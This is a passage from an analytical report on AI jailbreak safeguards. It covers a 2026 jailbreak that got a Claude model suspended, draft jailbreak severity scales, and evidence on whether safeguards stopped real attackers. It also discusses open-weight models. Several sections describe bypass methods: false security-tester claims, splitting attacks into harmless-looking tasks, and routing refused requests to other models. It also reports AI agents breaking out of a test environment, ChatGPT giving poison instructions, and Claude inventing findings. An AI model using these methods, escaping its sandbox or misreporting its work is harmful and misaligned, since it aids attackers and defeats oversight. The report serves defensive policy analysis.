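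Artificial Analysis lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Cisco, Gray Swan and Reflection among the launch partners for its index, and several of these companies make models or sell protection for them. Cisco has a different incentive, because alarming results may help it sell security products. AISI is part of the British government and sells nothing, but it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Either company could withdraw, leaving AISI to test finished products from the outside, without the early access that lets a developer fix weaknesses before release.

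## What happened when a jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5's release, a reported jailbreak led the US government to bar foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had retrained a classifier to block the technique. This is the clearest case of a jailbreak determining whether a company could sell a model. But Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow, and there was no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government intervened.

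### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cyber security. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

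On the Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide information about cyber attacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the White House had asked for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

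The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

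The US government had never used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 before it went offline.

### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration issued the order reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on general release as soon as Anthropic dealt with the problem. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated case and could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access.

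Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. It said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases by all the leading developers.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection. Most of these details come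 from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the model had done what it was meant to do. Her long experience with software flaws makes her opinion useful, but Anthropic chose to show her the report.

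Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would help explain the order, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### How much did the jailbreak unlock?

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

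These tests are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because Amazon's researchers had tried it on particular code. An attacker might have tried it on code with subtler flaws that Fable 5 could find and Haiku 4.5 could not, so the developer would still need to know whether the technique could unlock more dangerous answers.

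Anthropic says the technique unblocked only requests that were probably harmless and fell within the classifiers' safety margin, and that it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the order. Anthropic reports that they considered both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists did not think the original safeguards were generally weak, though strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing.

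The government may have had other evidence. According to AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, which summarises a WIRED report, the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some of Fable 5's safeguards. It is hard to give this claim much weight without knowing which safeguards failed or what the model then did.

The same summary describes a much stricter demand, that Fable 5 stay offline unless Anthropic could show that jailbreaks could not bypass its safeguards. No developer is likely to meet that standard. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible hostile prompt. But proving that a successful prompt exists doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find it, and a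 jailbreak that takes a year to find is much less dangerous than one that takes a minute.

The government eventually let Fable 5 return with a safeguard that blocked the reported technique nearly every time.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company also says the few answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

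The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, but even a small increase could be annoying because a single coding task can involve hundreds of requests. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of requests at random, a task with 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one interruption. At 0.5%, the chance would be 63%. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

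If Anthropic is right about how little the jailbreak unlocked, these users got little extra security in return. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the user may get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The new classifier therefore reduces the danger mainly if the jailbreak could have unlocked more than the report showed.

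Much of the 18-day delay was probably due to reviewing the evidence and negotiating with the government rather than to retraining. Anthropic's 2025 repair test suggests that retraining takes hours and deployment takes days.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, which makes sense if the government was willing to rely on trusted users instead of resistance to jailbreaks.

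Anthropic also opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said a team would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Faster handling of reports would partly address Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that developers decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Officials made a similar complaint about Anthropic, but unlike most people who report a jailbreak, they could take the product off the market.

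Anthropic's other promises concerned the government itself:

- Before a broad release, officials will get expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
- Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- The company will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes so that officials can test them independently.
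- It will provide computing power for government research and show officials its reports on misuse before it publishes them.

American and British testers had attacked Fable 5 before its launch, so early access alone does not guarantee that they will find the next jailbreak first. But it gives officials a chance to object before millions of people start using the model.

### How Anthropic proposed to rate jailbreaks

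In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four scores, which cover much the same ground as the Frontier Model Forum's four questions:

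- **Capability gain** measures uplift. The top score of 4 is for answers at the level of an expert, or ones that greatly speed up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
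- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public, easy to use and works on many targets.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own commands on other people's computers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it then, when no other tool could, and finding it today, when every security scanner detects it.

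The table uses invented scores to show the arithmetic and adds an imaginary middle stage. It assumes the other three scores add up to 3 throughout.

| When the model finds the flaw | What else could find it | Capability gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Nothing | 4 | 7 |
| An imaginary middle stage | A few costly tools in expert hands | 2 | 5 |
| Today | Every scanner | 0 | Scoring stops at CJS-0 |

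The model's answer stays the same, but it helps an attacker less as other tools become as capable, so a rating needs to include the date it was made.

Reviewers can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a technique worked on only one vulnerability but that vulnerability was new, critical and present in widely used software, as Log4Shell was in 2021. They might also raise it if the developer had no quick way to fix the weakness, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others.

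### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The scale that the Frontier Model Forum published in November closely resembles Anthropic's draft and differs mainly in how it defines and combines the scores. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, helped write the forum's version.

| | Anthropic's draft | The forum's version 1.0 |
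|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | 4: expert-level help with severe consequences | 3: roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Role of capability gain | A zero stops the scoring | Sets both a lower and an upper limit on the effect of the other scores |
| Highest breadth | Not limited to a set number of attack types | 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesigning the technique |
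| Lowest ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Very high computing costs, privileged access or special equipment |
| Final rating | Total of four scores, which reviewers can raise | Combined scores for severity and likelihood, from low to critical |

In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that helps an attacker only slightly more than existing tools do could still get a high rating because it is easy to find and use. The forum's upper limit prevents this.

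The forum also stresses that a company may still need to fix a jailbreak with a score of zero through its ordinary security procedures. In *Explained*, Kumari describes version 1.0 as an initial release that the forum will test on different jailbreaks. It was still a draft that a government could not yet apply as a standard.

### Would a severity scale have prevented the order?

A scale might have slowed the dispute, but it would not have settled it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak had a capability gain of zero and would be rated CJS-0. Officials who believed the technique could unlock more would have given it a higher score. They and Anthropic would still have had to agree on which models to use for comparison and whether to score what Amazon's researchers obtained or what an attacker might obtain with the same technique.

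The draft also leaves unclear how to score the Amazon technique for ease of discovery. If the researchers only asked questions that any defender might ask, the technique should get the full score. But Amazon reported it privately, and a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score zero.

Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak scoring scale will have trouble gaining trust if it is run by the companies whose models are being scored. The newsletter's author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. He has an interest in this outcome because he is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, but the conflict of interest he describes is real, since a developer can keep its product on sale by giving a jailbreak a low score.

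He also draws a lesson from CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale security teams use to rate software flaws. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer is used for. The US cyber security agency has since replaced that approach with one that considers more factors. A jailbreak rating could mislead in the same way, because a technique that is harmless in a customer service chatbot may be dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers.

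### A condition that nobody had published

The shutdown supports the claim that resistance to jailbreaks has become a condition of selling the most capable models. It also gives developers a strong commercial reason to invest in safeguards, since a weakness found in three days kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks. But this condition differed from the one in Anthropic's written policy, which concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, so a developer that read the published policies would not have expected this jailbreak to stop sales.

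The treatment of other models makes the government's condition harder to identify. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours, yet GPT-5.5 was still publicly available when the government acted against Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That reason is coherent, because a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model could matter more than a large gap in those of a weaker one. But it justifies the order only if the Fable 5 jailbreak exposed some of the extra capability, which Anthropic denies.

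Politics may also have influenced the decision. Earlier in 2026, the administration had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for military contractors after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order targeted Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security. If the dispute with the Pentagon played a part, the same jailbreak in another company's model might have led only to a request for a fix.

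The episode offers little evidence that academic jailbreak papers helped prevent misuse. Amazon's researchers attacked a commercial product with safeguards, which is the kind of work that critics such as Rando want more of, and their report led directly to a new classifier. But if Anthropic and Moussouris describe the technique correctly, it didn't depend on the elaborate tricks found in much of the literature.

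The administration official also said any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". When Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similarly said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the order but called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

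Unclear rules can also weaken safeguards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A company that expects its product to be taken offline over a narrow jailbreak has a reason to hide such findings, while its competitors may benefit from exaggerating them.

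## Is there evidence that safeguards stopped real attackers?

Safeguards have blocked dangerous requests from real users, including some who tried hard to get around them. But no public evidence shows that a safeguard prevented an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Developers and outside researchers have also described spies, criminals and terrorists who got much of the help they wanted.

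### What would count as evidence?

A blocked request shows that a safeguard worked once, but it is weak evidence of prevention unless investigators can trace it to someone who meant harm. Even that person may have found the answer elsewhere. A banned account can be weaker evidence still, because the developer may have closed it after the user had everything they needed. Attackers complaining about a safeguard or spending money to get around it is stronger evidence, since the safeguard must have hindered them. The best evidence would be an attack that failed because the attacker couldn't get a model's help, but investigators would have to establish why it failed.

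It is hard to tell whether safeguards stopped real attackers, because attackers who give up rarely say why and each developer sees only its own service. Researchers can't recreate a real attack in an experiment either. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon".

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that safeguards worked, because large biological and chemical attacks are rare anyway. Several specialists interviewed for the same article cited the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on Tokyo trains. Suppose that without safeguards, AI would lead to one catastrophic attack every 20 years on average, at random times. The chance of no attack in *t* years would be e^(−*t*/20), which is 95% for one year and falls to 5% after about 60 years. Perfect safeguards would raise the one-year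 chance to 100%, so a year without an attack is almost as likely without safeguards as with them.

### Did a classifier make the catch?

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations, so the total includes both users whom a classifier stopped early and users whom investigators caught after long misuse. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Someone blocked at the first request leaves little to assess, so the sample probably underrepresents users who were stopped early. A rise in bans would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean more attackers or better detection.

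Individual cases are more useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the report can't show how often safeguards work. The five biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm.

In one of them, a classifier clearly caught the request. In May 2026, it blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but a military institute was going to do the work. Anthropic found evidence that the classifier had blocked every exchange about these requests, and investigated further.

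The investigators linked the request to an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks, and had built a system to send a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. This is good evidence that the classifier hindered the platform's users, but much weaker evidence that it prevented anything. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and kept improving the system. Claude wrote much of the code for it, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

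Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The researcher used only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3 protections in 2025. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models confined the researcher to these weaker ones, which provided mainly clerical help. If so, the safeguards reduced how much Claude helped but didn't end the project. But people also choose weaker models out of habit or to save money, so Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing with records of blocked attempts on the stronger models.

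In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed the request without a jailbreak because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. A classifier strict enough to block this request would probably also block a lot of vaccine research.

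The other two biology cases concerned toxins and venoms. In one, a researcher working for a national programme asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. All five cases involved people with scientific training, and several had state support, so they provide little evidence about the untrained attackers Anthropic had in mind when it designed ASL-3.

### Attackers who split up the work

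Outside biology, Anthropic's safeguards often stopped users who made blunt requests but not those who were patient. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker who was building spying tools. The safeguards did less well when the attacker split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks across several sessions.

A group in Yemen did the same while developing software to guide rockets. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, but nothing suggests this was because Claude withheld help. Within hours, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had also built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. Anthropic has since launched classifiers aimed at weapons development and powerful explosives.

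Splitting the work across conversations is effective because each one may look like ordinary engineering to a classifier that checks it alone. Reviewing the whole account can reveal the pattern, but often too late to do more than limit the harm.

Only one case in the September report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, and it concerned distillation (training another model on a stronger model's answers). This is encouraging because Anthropic's strongest safeguards protect Fable. But Fable 5 was available for only about 65 of the 274 days from the start of December to the end of August, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

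### The people who asked ChatGPT about poisons

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded its model in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

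The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

In the most troubling example, the user made no attempt to disguise the request. A Korean newspaper article on the investigation, *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), describes a user who asked ChatGPT early in 2026 how to make a banned poison and said it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. Resistance to jailbreaks is of little use if a model answers openly harmful requests like this one.

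OpenAI banned the users, so its monitoring or review did catch them, but only after the model had answered their questions. A ban helps more when the attacker needs the model for longer. A poisoner may need only one answer, while someone attempting a biological weapon could lose access to a model they would need for months. The trial with novices suggests that even good answers might not have been enough to make such a weapon.

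OpenAI did not report these users to the authorities. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains that US law generally doesn't require it to, and that it contacts the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the hundreds of users were planning a crime and how many were curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. To judge how well ChatGPT's safeguards worked, they would also need to know how many similar requests it refused. Claude, Gemini and Grok received such requests too.

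### Spies who claimed to be security testers

The best-documented failure in cyber security is a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

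The attackers bypassed Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Four months earlier, Anthropic had introduced blocking classifiers with Opus 4, but at launch those covered only biological weapons.

Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity through its monitoring in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and alerted the affected organisations. This probably limited the damage, but some attacks may have failed because of Claude's mistakes rather than the safeguards. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work.

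Critics consider tricks such as false identities and role-play too trivial to deserve another paper. GTG-1002 shows that such tricks can matter outside the laboratory, but not that more papers about them would have helped, because researchers already knew that they worked. Claude lacked a safeguard that could recognise an attack made of innocent-looking steps and stop it early. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards.

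### What former Boko Haram members described

In July 2026, the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich published a study of how Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria, uses AI. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said the group's two main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosives.

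The former members said the chatbots sometimes refused, but that the refusals were manageable. Foreign jihadists had taught selected commanders how to jailbreak the models. Users could ask the trainers for help if a model still refused, and they switched to another account if a company blocked one. Both factions set up special units to manage accounts and subscriptions and to pass the chatbots' answers to the fighters.

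These accounts describe several kinds of failure. The group bypassed the safeguards when it jailbroke a model to get forbidden advice on explosives. Account bans failed when users had spare accounts. Other questions were probably outside what the safeguards were meant to block. For example, Pearl mentions fighters who asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and notes that a good book could have helped them just as much.

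The evidence has serious limits. According to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, the study has no forensic evidence or company records linking the group to the chatbots. It relies on what former members remember and believe, and Juelich says the study can't determine whether AI made the group more effective. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*) that the findings fit his own work, which suggests that AI improves what such groups can already do rather than creating new kinds of attack.

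Much of the evidence is also old. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although HSToday reports training sessions as late as 2025. So most of what they described probably happened before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their stronger biological safeguards, which would not have covered ordinary bombs. The study is better evidence that refusal training fails against a trained group than that today's classifiers would fail against one.

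The refusals had some effect, since the group had to rely on trainers and spare accounts to get round them. Someone without that support might have got less help from the tools. But commanders also kept most ordinary fighters from using them, so the study can't show how many people the refusals alone would have stopped.

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and rogue AI, and give too little attention to terrorists. The Boko Haram interviews support this criticism. However, some terrorist uses would be very hard to block because they involve ordinary help with writing. For example, DW reports that a 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025.

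### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems without an outside user tricking them into it. This differs from GTG-1002, where Claude also worked largely without supervision, but people picked the victims and lied about the purpose.

Safeguards against jailbreaks are meant to recognise users who want forbidden help. In a test of hacking skills, the developer asks for an attack on purpose, and the danger is that the model will attack systems it has no permission to touch. Preventing that requires secure test environments, limits on network access and close monitoring of the model. Some of the monitoring could serve both purposes. But neither the Hugging Face attack nor the prevention of a similar one would be evidence of whether resistance to users' jailbreaks works.

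### What could developers release?

Developers already hold much of the information that outsiders need. Anthropic publishes figures on content moderation and enforcement for some features of Claude.ai under European law, as well as its threat reports. To show whether safeguards prevent misuse, developers could add:

- which safeguard first flagged each serious case, and how many harmful answers the user had already received;
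- how many blocked requests human reviewers examined, and how many they judged to be malicious;
- what users did after a block, such as stopping, rewording the request, choosing a weaker model or opening another account;
- how often monitoring detected the successful jailbreaks that bounty hunters later reported.

Developers could also estimate how many attackers they miss, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose classifiers flag 60 malicious accounts, investigators independently find 40, and 24 accounts are on both lists. The classifiers caught 24 of the investigators' 40 accounts, or 60%. If they catch 60% of all malicious accounts, the total is about 100. The two lists contain 76 different accounts, so about 24 have escaped both. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. The estimate will be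 too low if the most careful attackers avoid both kinds of detection, but it would still be more informative than a count of bans.

A developer could also roughly estimate what a classifier prevents, at least on its own service, by running the classifier over old conversations with a model that had no classifier. Reviewers would then check how much help malicious users got after the point where the classifier would have intervened.

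One company's figures would not be enough, as the chikungunya case shows. Anthropic recorded a blocked request, while a competitor may have recorded an ordinary conversation about the same research. Developers already share some intelligence about attackers, so they could let a government institute or another trusted body check how often people blocked by one company get the same help from another. The results could be published as totals, without naming users or describing how they got past the safeguards.

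## Do open-weight models make the safeguards pointless?

Open-weight models limit how long safeguards can hold back an attacker. A developer can keep an attacker from using its newest model, but within months the attacker can usually download one that is nearly as capable and has no classifier. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it and on what other obstacles keep the attacker from getting a weapon.

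### Switching to a model that answers

If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another. The platform in the chikungunya case did this automatically, sending requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. The help an attacker can get therefore depends on the most capable model that will comply. Making the best-guarded model even harder to jailbreak achieves little if a nearly as capable model answers the same requests without a jailbreak.

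SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how 52 models responded to dangerous biology questions. The share of questions a model refused ranged from under 10% to almost all. Every open-weight model tested refused fewer than half, so an attacker using one could often get an answer without a jailbreak.

A developer also loses control over copies of a model that others download. The developer can run classifiers and ban users on its own service, but not on someone else's computer, and it can't recall a downloaded copy. The model's refusal training remains, but whoever holds the copy can alter it. Justin Cappos, a cyber security professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

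The largest models are a partial exception because few people own computers that can run them. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Many users will instead rely on a cloud company to run the model, an arrangement that the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy describes in a commentary on terrorist misuse. That company could add its own classifiers and monitoring, but attackers would look for a company that didn't.

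Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested a few open-weight models for biological risks in 2026. In an interview with RAND, she said that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could remove them.

But she also called getting information out of a model one small step towards an attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The trial with novices supports her point, because people with unguarded models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than people without them. But the trial used models from mid-2025. The best open-weight models probably reached that level some months later, and those available in late 2026 are stronger.

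### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

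The lag in cyber security may be somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts it at four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025.

That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulation than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it came out. AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it treats the simulation results as weaker evidence.

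More recent estimates don't show the gap closing further. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, its *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July either, because AISI and Epoch use different tests.

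Price gives attackers another reason to switch to open-weight models. AISI estimated that one long run of its network simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford only a few runs with Opus could make dozens with DeepSeek, which may partly make up for DeepSeek being the weaker model.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose safeguards on closed models work perfectly, and open-weight models acquire each new dangerous ability *L* months after closed models do. Suppose defenders also need *D* months to prepare, starting when the first closed model with that ability comes out. The safeguards would then reduce the time attackers have the ability before defences are ready from *D* months to *D* − *L* months, or to zero if *L* is longer than *D*.

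| Time defenders need | Exposure without safeguards | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 24 months | 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |

The delay helps most where defenders can act quickly, as they often can with software. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems. OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel shows how many flaws a developer can find in such a period, although a fix protects only the people who install it.

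Biological defences are closer to the bottom row. RAND (2026) warned, when announcing its strategy against biological attacks that involve AI, that some of the protections it recommends will take years to build and test. A few months' delay will cover only a small part of that work if governments wait for a dangerous model before they start, but it is worth more if they have already done most of the work.

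Skilled attackers can sometimes get past real safeguards, so the safeguards delay them by less than the full lag between closed and open-weight models. But the delay recurs with each generation of models. As long as closed developers stay ahead and guard their models well, people who depend on open-weight models will remain some months behind. This makes attackers weaker than they would otherwise be, but it doesn't stop their tools from improving.

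Some attackers evidently think the best closed models are worth the effort of getting past their safeguards. The Chinese group GTG-1002 used Claude in 2025 and lied to get around its refusals, although it could have downloaded an open-weight model. Perhaps Claude was better at the work, or perhaps lying worked so easily that the group had no reason to switch. If the second explanation is right, stronger safeguards would lead more attackers to use open-weight models.

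If attackers switched to an open-weight model, the developer could no longer see what they were doing. CBS News points out that Anthropic could detect and ban the users in its biology cases partly because they were using a service it ran. A safeguard that drives an attacker to a weaker model reduces the help the attacker gets, but it may also remove the best chance of catching them. If the attacker needs only a simple answer, losing that chance could easily matter more than reducing the help.

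### Do the most dangerous abilities stay closed for longer?

An average lag can hide large differences between abilities. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The leading American models scored an average of 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed.

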